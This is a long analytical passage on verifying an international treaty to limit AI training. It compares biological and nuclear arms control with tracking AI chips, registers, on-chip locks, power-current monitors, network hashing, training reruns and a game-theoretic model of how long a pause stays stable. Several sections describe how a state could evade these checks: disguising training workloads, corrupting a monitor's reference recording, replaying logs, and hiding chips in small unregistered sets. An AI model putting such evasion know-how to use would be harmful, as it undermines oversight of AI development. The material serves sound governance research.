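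The BWC bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", without listing forbidden microbes or setting a permitted weight. A vaccine developer may need to grow the same bacterium as a weapons maker, and a limit on stocks would mean little because a culture that doubles every half hour grows about a millionfold in ten hours. A state could destroy all but one vial and later rebuild its stock, much as a developer could restore a model from one remaining copy.

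The treaty also has no inspectorate or formal verification. Its negotiators doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons programme from legitimate research without intrusive access, and many governments thought biological weapons had little military value. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Parties spent six years negotiating inspections, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would risk exposing commercial and defence secrets.

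The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three original sponsors, violated it on a huge scale. In the 1970s it built up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and secretly developed weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

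A ban on a purpose therefore gave the Soviet Union's rivals a legal standard but no reliable way to check Soviet compliance.

### Two smallpox stocks and a synthetic relative

Smallpox seemed better suited to control of a physical stock because, after vaccination ended its natural spread in 1977, the virus survived only in laboratories. The World Health Organization (WHO) persuaded almost all of them to destroy or transfer their samples, and since the 1980s only two sites have had permission to keep the virus. One is in Atlanta, and the other moved from Moscow to Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO teams regularly inspect both for safety.

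Those visits cannot show that no other samples exist. In 2014 workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s in a storage room on a government research campus in Maryland. Tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow.

Published genetic information then weakened the control further. Scientists had published the smallpox virus's genetic sequence in the 1990s, when turning one that long back into a virus was not practical. In 2017 it became known that a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta had made horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox is not known to cause serious disease in people, and the team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The work reportedly took about six months and cost around $100,000.

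The team published its results in January 2018 after two other journals declined them. Critics argued that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox, while Evans replied that experts already knew this was possible. In 2002, other scientists had made the polio virus from its published sequence, which supports Evans's reply. But the horsepox team showed that the approach also worked for a virus with about 28 times as much genetic material.

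Destroying the samples in Atlanta and Koltsovo would therefore no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Someone who has the virus's genetic sequence still needs DNA, a suitable laboratory and considerable skill, and governments can control some of these. The WHO forbids other laboratories to hold more than a fifth of the virus's genetic material, and many DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences. These barriers are far lower than those facing someone with a bomb design, and they fall as DNA becomes cheaper and easier to make.

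### Is there a scarce physical step?

Controls on copied information have worked best where anyone who has the information must still do something physical that is difficult, slow and easy to notice. The table shows whether the earlier cases and AI models meet this condition.

| What people can copy | What they still need before they can use it for harm | How scarce that is |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon design | Plutonium or enriched uranium, specialised plants and precision parts | Very scarce, and most buyers need years |
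| Encryption code | An ordinary computer | Not scarce |
| The genetic sequence of a virus | Made-to-order DNA, a laboratory and skilled staff | Fairly scarce, but becoming less so |
| An AI model's weights | Chips with enough memory and speed | Scarce for large-scale use, much less so for a few copies |

Running a model on chips resembles nuclear production in some ways. A chip that one party is using is unavailable to others, few companies can make advanced chips, and anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once needs a great many of them. *If Anyone Builds It* sets its limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because it is very rare and expensive for an individual to own more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on still larger operations, for which a government or company needs thousands of AI chips for several months and cannot simply download them.

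For smaller operations, running a model is closer to using encryption software than to enriching uranium. A few dozen chips can run even a very large open-weight model, and a user can rent them from a company in another country. Millions of AI chips are already doing legal work, whereas few organizations legitimately own a uranium centrifuge plant. Libya took about three years after receiving centrifuges to test one successfully, but someone with suitable chips can start using a downloaded model the same day. The chips can also be reused, unlike the uranium in a bomb.

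The protection that chip controls provide also depends on the type of harm. A model that helps design a nuclear weapon may help its user avoid some dead ends, as Warren feared Morland's article would, but the user still has to obtain uranium. A model that breaks into computer networks needs no further material, so obtaining the chips may be the last physical obstacle. A treaty that controls only large clusters could prevent someone from running thousands of copies of such a model, but not from using one copy to attack a hospital.

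## AI chips as the controlled material

Even this limited protection requires a treaty body to know where the chips are. The table compares fissile material, AI chips and model weights on the six conditions behind the older treaties.

| Condition | Fissile material | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved | Yes, apart from reactor production and decay, which operators record | Yes | No, because copying leaves the original unchanged |
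| Scarce production | Yes, few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Yes, one to three companies at the key steps | Only for the first copy |
| Physical trace | Radiation and particles | Heat and power use at large sites, nothing distinctive from a single chip | None |
| Stable definition | Yes | Partly, because speed rises with each generation and AI chips shade into other chips | No |
| Final destruction | Yes, but slow | Yes, unless a factory supplies a replacement | Only for copies that inspectors know about |
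| Rivalrous use | Yes | Yes | No |

Chips are easier to destroy than plutonium, because a shredder can destroy a chip in seconds, while using up plutonium in a reactor takes years. However, chips are harder to detect from physical traces and harder to define as a controlled material, and these two problems cause most of the practical difficulties.

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could account for them as they do for nuclear fuel assemblies. Suppose a country registers 500,000 chips, receives 40,000, ships 10,000 and destroys 15,000 in front of inspectors. It should have 515,000 left. If inspectors count only 514,800, the register shows which 200 are missing and where they were last recorded. At a plutonium plant, measurement error would hide a loss of that proportion. A loss of 200 chips matters because, based on MIRI's estimate that 16 H100s could complete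 a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, 200 could do it in about two months.

The account does not show who is using a chip, since the chip's owner can rent it over the internet to someone on another continent. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let customers in non-party countries rent monitored chips, although its notes suggest that parties could ban this too.

### A short chain of suppliers

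AI chips are made by printing patterns on silicon wafers. To print the finest patterns, a factory needs lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells these machines, and it delivers a few dozen a year.

A factory builds up a chip's circuits layer by layer over several months. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, according to *If Anyone Builds It*. Most AI chips come from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. NVIDIA designs most of these chips, though Google and Amazon design their own.

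An AI processor would sit idle if its data arrived slowly, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Three companies make nearly all of this memory. For the second quarter of 2025, the market analyst Counterpoint Research put SK Hynix's share at 62%, Micron's at 21% and Samsung's at 17%. The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step as well, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative of comparable scale or quality.

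The AI chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the civilian goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls because of their nuclear uses.

China is building a second supply chain for AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it already produces some notable AI chips, but they still consider it feasible to monitor production. In June 2025 BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip in 2026. Chinese factories print these chips with older lithography machines because ASML is not allowed to sell them EUV machines. In December 2025 Reuters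 reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which had not yet produced a working chip.

Experts disagree about how far China lags in chipmaking. Ansari cites one assessment that it is generations behind and another that its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. A Chinese chip supply chain would remove much of the pressure on China to join a treaty, since other countries could no longer deny it chips. A treaty could still work if China joined, because inspectors could monitor Chinese factories.

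### Twenty million chips, and some missing

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to break down the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips by owner. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to specific companies and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for.

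That is a loose limit, since a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 each. But factory and sales records put an upper bound on how many chips could be hidden, as reactor records do for plutonium. Nothing similar exists for model weights.

AI chips emit no radiation that a port's detectors could pick up, and smugglers exploit this. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 per H100, the price in the MIRI draft, that would be about 5,000 chips.

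A larger leak started at the factory. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies, which are unpackaged pieces of silicon, for companies secretly buying on Huawei's behalf. TSMC had counted its output correctly but did not know the real customer.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025), as quoted by Ansari, reports that most assessments find chip diversion relatively small and insignificant. That is fair if the aim is to keep China well behind in total computing power, since 140,000 chips are less than 1% of today's world stock. But diversion on that scale would be significant under a treaty that requires a cluster of 17 H100s to be declared.

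These leaks are also weaker evidence about a treaty than they seem, because they happened under American export controls, which China opposes and which do not track chips after their sale. Under a treaty, the importing government would have promised to help find smuggled chips, and every chip would have a recorded destination. Inspectors would still have to consider whether that government was running the smuggling itself.

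### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from few suppliers. They rate hardware high on all four properties, and data and algorithms low or medium on each. They rate trained models low on detectability and quantifiability, and high only on the concentration of suppliers, presumably because few organisations can train a leading model.

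The paper's comparison of AI chips with uranium follows the production process. Mines and enrichment plants turn ore into reactor fuel or bomb material, much as factories turn raw materials into chips, which are then used to train models. Both processes are slow, expensive and open to monitoring. But the paper acknowledges that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and isn't used up.

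This correction changes which precedents are useful. Inspectors have some experience with centrifuges. Baker describes how, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA continuously monitored the places where Iran made and stored them. However, the data and electricity needed to use a stolen chip are much easier to get than the uranium needed to use a stolen centrifuge.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, takes the comparison further. It recommends treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and argues that computing power determines AI capabilities much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. The second claim is weaker, because better algorithms keep increasing what the same chips can produce. Belfield, a co-author of the 2024 study, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the NPT, but adds that governments need not commit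 to it soon. Hatz notes a political drawback of such plans: a group of advanced states would control the hardware, which could deepen the divide between them and the states outside the group.

Baker concludes with "qualified optimism" that preparation could make the obstacles to verification manageable, including fear of spying, cost and missing legal powers. Governments would first need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them, as well as a modest inspection system that they could strengthen quickly. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, covering only research reactors at first.

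The argument covers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips, and its cost estimate shows why that matters. Inspectors would draw serial numbers at random from the register and ask operators to produce those chips. To find at least one missing chip with probability p, when M of the N registered chips have gone, they must examine:

chips to examine = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Baker assumed that a serious violation would require at least 10,000 chips for a year. With 20.2 million registered chips, inspectors could have a 90% chance of discovering a diversion of that size by examining about 4,650 chips a year. Baker estimated that interrupted work would cost about 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. The estimate for chips is deliberately high because it assumes that AI chips produce all world output.

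About 32 H100s running for a year could exceed MIRI's training limit. To have the same chance of noticing that 32 chips were missing, inspectors would have to examine about 1.45 million chips a year, over 300 times as many. Seals on whole racks and automatic readings would reduce the work, but Baker's reassuring comparison with nuclear costs no longer holds. His optimism is still reasonable for a treaty that aims to catch very large secret projects, but it becomes less so as the treaty forbids smaller training runs.

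Sastry and colleagues accept a similar limit. They expect progress in hardware and software to erode controls on chips, so governments can influence when a capability spreads but perhaps not whether it does. They also recommend against restricting consumer hardware, so some risky capabilities will eventually be possible on uncontrolled chips.

Events since 2024 have made these limits more pressing. Open-weight models, which people can use without doing the controlled training themselves, now trail the best closed models by months. Ansari reports that startups have also trained models with up to 10 billion weights at sites on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One of these models, INTELLECT-1, was trained on a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or a seventeenth of the MIRI limit. The concentration of suppliers, on which both studies relied, has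 held up better.

### Registers, notices and factory monitoring

The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* gives each party 120 days to move its covered chip clusters into declared facilities and send the agency a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Each party must update its register at least every 90 days.

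A party must give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within its own borders, and let the agency observe the move. For shipments abroad, the sender and receiver agree on the route and custody with the agency. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction, and nobody may salvage parts without permission. These rules stop an owner from writing off a chip as scrap and continuing to use it.

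Newer chips do more work, so a plain count would mislead inspectors. The draft instead scores each chip by multiplying its operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so its score is 15,840. Including the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. NVIDIA's B200, which followed the H100, is about 2.3 times as fast. Seven B200s therefore fall just under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and a standard server with eight exceeds it.

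Gathering chips at a few sites makes them easier to inspect, but also easier to bomb. The drafters mention that Iran had agreed to run its centrifuges at only two sites, both of which Israel and the United States attacked in June 2025. They consider this an advantage because it limits what a violator can do before others respond. A government deciding whether to declare its chips could see it as a reason not to.

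The agency would track new chips from memory and processor fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared cluster. A plant whose output the agency cannot track would have to stop making AI chips. Baker suggests several overlapping checks, including meters on the production machines, records of the materials a factory buys, and guards at the exits who look for undeclared shipments. A factory that under-reported its output would have to get past all of these checks.

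American and Soviet inspectors did something similar for thirteen years under the 1987 missile treaty, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles that left a former missile plant. A missile is easy to recognise by its size. According to the MIRI draft, a chip's outward appearance reveals little about its function, although an expert can identify today's AI chips by their large memory and matrix-multiplication circuits. In the Huawei case, however, the dies left TSMC without memory. An inspector at that stage would need to see the design, which is among a chip company's most valuable secrets.

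Treaty parties could also monitor the supplies and equipment used to make chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tracking raw materials and parts as moderately feasible within one to three years, but doubts that the raw materials are specific enough to AI for this to be worthwhile. EUV machines are a better target because they are few and enormous. The MIRI draft would normally let parties sell each other chips, but the agency would assess each sale of such equipment for the risk that the buyer might leave the treaty. Most AI chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that left with a working factory could keep making them.

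Most of the factories that make AI chips are in Taiwan, which could not easily sign a treaty because many governments do not recognise it as a state. The drafters suggest nuclear safeguards as a model for solving this. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the agency.

The register deliberately exempts owners of 16 H100s or fewer, and parties promise only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect stockpiling. A buyer who quietly acquired 63 sets of 16 would have 1,008 H100s. The drafters expect few chips to remain unregistered once parties have registered their clusters, but they could have closed this gap by requiring every chip to be registered at the factory.

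### Building checks into the chip

Engineers could also make chips that produce evidence about their own location and use, or that stop working if they lack permission. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Five of them are directly relevant to tracking chips.

| Mechanism | What it would add | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | A record of each chip from factory to destruction | Near-term |
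| Location check by software | Evidence of roughly where a running chip is | Near-term |
| On-chip metering | A count of operations that the owner cannot alter | Needs research and development |
| Off-switch or expiring licence | A way to stop or slow a chip after its sale | Needs research and development |
| Shared cryptographic control | Large training runs that start only if several parties approve | Speculative |

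To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number, and the chip returns the number signed with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 km per second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

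The location check fails if someone extracts a chip's key and uses it to answer from another machine. It also can't locate a chip that is switched off, so inspectors would have to decide whether a chip that doesn't respond is faulty, a spare in storage or stolen. NVIDIA took a small step towards such checks in December 2025, when it announced optional software that lets data centre operators see where their chips are.

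Metering could build on the counters an H100 already has for its operations, memory use and communication with other chips. But engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's internal software could probably falsify their readings. A more secure design by James Petrie scatters thousands of small circuits across the chip. Each has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and a new signed licence tops it up. When the allowance runs out, the circuit disables the part of the chip it controls. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks this is too few transistors once designers add protection against attacks that manipulate the chip's voltage or measure its power use.

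The harder problem with locking chips is deciding who issues the licences that unlock them. If one government issues them, it can switch off another country's chips during a dispute, and few states would accept that. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring the approval of all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

Ansari argues that chips do not need to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence for inspectors, as with a seal on a nuclear container. A state with an advanced laboratory could defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be implausibly expensive. This argument is convincing for projects that need thousands of chips, but less so if a few dozen are enough. A state could also have a weakness built into a whole production run at the factory.

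Estimates of when these mechanisms could be ready mostly come from a single 2024 report by Onni Aarne and colleagues. *If Anyone Builds It* cites the report's estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state cheating in secret, with less secure versions available in months. Ansari cites 18 months to four years of development, then another four years before enough of the world's chips have the mechanisms. On those figures, work that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A few governments can insist on such features because chipmaking is concentrated. Ansari expects that concentration to last until about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one.

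The MIRI drafters knew of no significant progress in the year after Aarne's report. They hope that owners could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if registers already showed where the chips were. Until then, the only feasible options they see are gathering the chips at declared sites or destroying them.

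## Hardware limits before and during training

Gathering chips at declared sites gives inspectors the most control before a model exists, when there is no file to copy and training a leading model requires running thousands of chips for weeks. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives much the same reasons as Sastry and colleagues for checking computing power, and adds that developers cannot do without it.

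Training also requires fast connections between chips, which work on different parts of the job and constantly exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is 1.6 × 10¹² bits. A link of 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft counts separate machines as one cluster, would take about a minute to carry it. A run that sent a full set at each of 100,000 steps would spend 74 days on communication. AI data centres use much faster links, and the draft would let the agency restrict those links so that chips could serve users but not train large models.

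### Where the proposals set their limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026 and found that only four set a numerical threshold. Besides Scher and colleagues' agreement, these are *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The other four, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, focus on how to check compliance and do not specify a threshold.

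| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 100 H100s, ban above about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above about 1,000 H100s, ban above about 100,000 |

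Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre state their speed limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts at the H100's 16-bit speed.

The loosest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times the strictest, 10²⁴. MIRI's researchers estimated that 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, so their cap would have forbidden training many existing models. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁷ by then. Miotti's 2023 treaty text started at 10²⁴, and the later plan permits training runs a thousand times larger.

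A speed limit gives inspectors time even if they miss the start of a run. A cluster computing at Miotti and colleagues' maximum speed would need about 3.2 years to reach their training cap. At Aguirre's maximum speed, which is ten times higher, it would take 116 days.

### Free, reported and prohibited runs

The MIRI draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the agency. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, would fall just under that limit. From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, a party must report the run before it starts and supply all the training code and an estimate of the total computation. Agency staff get supervised access to the training data and can ask for copies of the model as it develops. They also agree in advance which small changes the developer may make during the run. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is prohibited unless the agency's council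 grants an exemption.

In its notes, *If Anyone Builds It* describes the middle band as requiring reports but not approval, but the treaty text is stricter. The agency may refuse a run if it gets too little access to the data. If it does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved, but it can extend that deadline any number of times, subject to appeal. In effect, a university that wants to train a medical model would need a permit.

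### How long a violation takes

Breakout time, the time between a party's decision to break a limit and its possession of the prohibited item, depends here mainly on the number of chips. The draft assumes that developers train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that they keep the chip half busy. Each chip then does about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second:

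time in seconds = FLOP limit ÷ (number of H100s × 10¹⁵)

| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 116 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |

A developer could not achieve the shortest times, because a small run cannot keep so many chips busy. Even so, occasional visits to large sites would usually miss a run. If inspectors came on one random day in every 90, they would have a 13% chance of arriving during a 12-day run on 1,000 chips and a 1.3% chance of arriving during a 28-hour run on 10,000 chips.

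Inspections prompted by suspicion would also be too slow for the larger site. The draft gives the host 24 hours to grant access and suggests inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of an international airport. If inspectors set out only after the host agreed, the training run could finish before they arrived.

The IAEA faces a slower version of this problem. It estimates that a state would need about one to three weeks to turn pure plutonium compounds into weapon components, and it aims to detect their diversion within a month. By similar reasoning, inspectors would have to check a site with 10,000 H100s about once a day. Ansari rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft therefore requires continuous checks at every declared cluster, using instruments and cameras as well as people.

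The drafters set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP, below the level they consider dangerous, so passing it would not be like completing a bomb. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, 10,000 chips would need another 115 days to reach it after crossing the cap. Better algorithms would shorten that margin. Stopping a run early is also safer than stopping it late, because an interrupted run leaves a partly trained model that someone could copy and continue training elsewhere.

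### Logs and human inspectors

Continuous checks start with the operator declaring what each group of chips has been doing. Inspectors then have to determine whether the declared work happened as described and whether the chips did anything else, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as separate questions.

The simplest evidence is an AI company's own records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries. They could read, but not change, staff messages, code, work logs and data on chip use. Companies already keep most of these records, so the scheme could start without new technology. Inspectors could also question staff and use AI systems to search the records.

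This is probably the fastest way to begin, and a company would find it hard to forge messages, code and logs that were all consistent. The commentary is less convincing when it argues that inspections would do companies little harm because rival states can already steal their secrets. A thief may fail or get only part of what they want, whereas these inspectors would have a right to read nearly everything. Governments would be even less willing to open military data centres.

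Data on chip use also need an independent check because the operator's software collects them. The operator could invent the figures or replay old ones from permitted work.

### Measuring the power supply

An inspector can avoid relying on that software by measuring a chip's electricity supply. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a close relative of the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples while the chip trained or ran 17 language models, or did other work. A program learned to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip periodically pauses its heavy arithmetic to update the weights, which changes the current.

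Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and tested whether a program could recognise each disguise after learning from the other three. It recognised three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. It recognised the fourth in only 48% to 88% of cases, but an extra rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

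Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a monitor that learned the supply current pattern of the operator's declared work, rather than that of forbidden training, and raised an alarm when the pattern changed. In a test on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

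The monitor's weak point is the reference recording. If inspectors leave out some of the declared work, constant false alarms alert them to the problem. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to accept training. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm level made it miss one kind of hidden training completely, with no warning to the inspectors. They would therefore have to control the chip closely while making the recording.

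Both studies used a single chip, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights. At Kimpson's false-alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce over 1,100 alarms an hour. A large training run should disturb many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, but nobody has tested this on a large cluster.

### Recording what enters and leaves

Inspectors can use network records to check whether results from undeclared work left a data centre. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues designed a device that would sit on every data link between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility,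 where staff would check that it fitted the declared work.

As with a chip register, inspectors need to check only a random sample of the records. With 3,200 checks, they have a 96% chance of catching an operator who has misreported 0.1% of the records. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles.

Passive optical splitters would let both sides watch the hashes, so neither would have to trust a processor that the other had built. The device would make it harder to get a model out after a secret run, but it would not prevent the run. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying drives out or adding an unrecorded link. Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

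### Rerunning part of the training

Inspectors can check that a declared run happened as described by repeating parts of it. The developer saves the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a hash of each saved version so they can detect later changes. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training steps from the saved model with the declared data, and compare the results.

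The two results may not match exactly, because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore measures how far apart they are:

error = distance between the rerun and declared weights ÷ distance the weights moved during the rerun

If the weights move 10 units during the rerun and finish 0.1 units from the declared result, the error is 1%. Inspectors accept the run if the largest error is below a tolerance. They set that tolerance by rerunning parts of a run they know was reported honestly.

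Suppose a run at the treaty's cap has 30,000 intervals of equal size and the developer has falsified 1% of them. Inspectors who rerun 300 intervals have a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The reruns take 1% of the original computation, or 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s can do in about a week. An agency would therefore not need a data centre as large as the ones it inspects. However, it would probably miss a developer who had falsified only one interval.

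*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces this weakness by recording a signed fingerprint of the weights at every step. Inspectors can then see whether each step began where the previous one ended, and they repeat only a few steps in full. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The system was meant to help scientists trust one another's results. Its faster version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that signs the records, which is risky if the developer is a government.

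A truthful record of one run does not rule out a second run at the same site. To look for one, inspectors can estimate how much computation the chips could have done and subtract the declared work. This is a form of material accountancy, and as at plutonium plants, the same percentage error can hide more at a larger site. In a 30-day month, 100,000 H100s do about 2.6 × 10²⁶ useful operations, so a 1% error could hide two runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The open research problems in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* include estimating more accurately how busy chips should be and how much power they should draw.

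### How ready these methods are

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed rely on on-site inspectors, while only three include rerunning declared work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, which would include building and installing special verification hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a determined state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. The two views are compatible, and the experiments of 2026 have begun that research. They show that several of the methods can work on one chip or a small model, but not yet that the methods would work against a government with 100,000 chips.

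Until they do, the MIRI draft has a crude alternative. If the agency cannot establish what a cluster is doing, the owner must switch it off, and inspectors verify that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable because one site can cut power to all its chips at once. But it would be very expensive because most of those chips do legal work, so governments would be reluctant to use it for long.

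Hardware limits are easier to enforce when a training run needs one large, tightly connected cluster. Inspectors lose some of this advantage as developers learn to spread training over many sites with slower links. MIRI expects such advances, along with better algorithms, to make indirect measurements such as power and network use less reliable. The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research into distributed training.

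### A response time that shrinks

Detecting a violation is useful only if other governments still have time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show how that time could shrink during a pause even if nobody cheats. In the model, two countries, one six months behind the other, stop improving their AI models for 36 months but continue safety research. Both keep adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. Gan assumes that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so each year of waiting doubles how fast a country could progress if it resumed work.

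If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. After a year of compliance it would need only 8.61 months, and after two years 5.74 months, though the gap between the two countries' models would look the same throughout.

Gan then asks when each country would rather comply than cheat. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each of them, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2 to the cheat. If monitors discover the advance in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both are back in a race. Let m be the average number of discoveries per month that monitoring would produce if someone cheated, and w the number of months available to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if:

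m × w ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)) ≈ 0.383

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. This limits m to about 0.056, so the response time must be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9. After that, the agreement would no longer be in both countries' interest, because adequate monitoring would cost more than the 1.5 gained by avoiding a race.

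The date when cooperation ends depends on the terms. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research and inspectors verified it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring, without the extra safety research, would extend it to month 31.8. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. If a government took two months to respond to a discovery, the original end date would move earlier, to month 10.9.

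These figures are illustrative, and Gan stresses that they do not estimate how long a real treaty would last. The values for cooperation and cheating are not based on evidence, and Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The response time depends heavily on how similar the rivals are. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the two could never make an agreement work.

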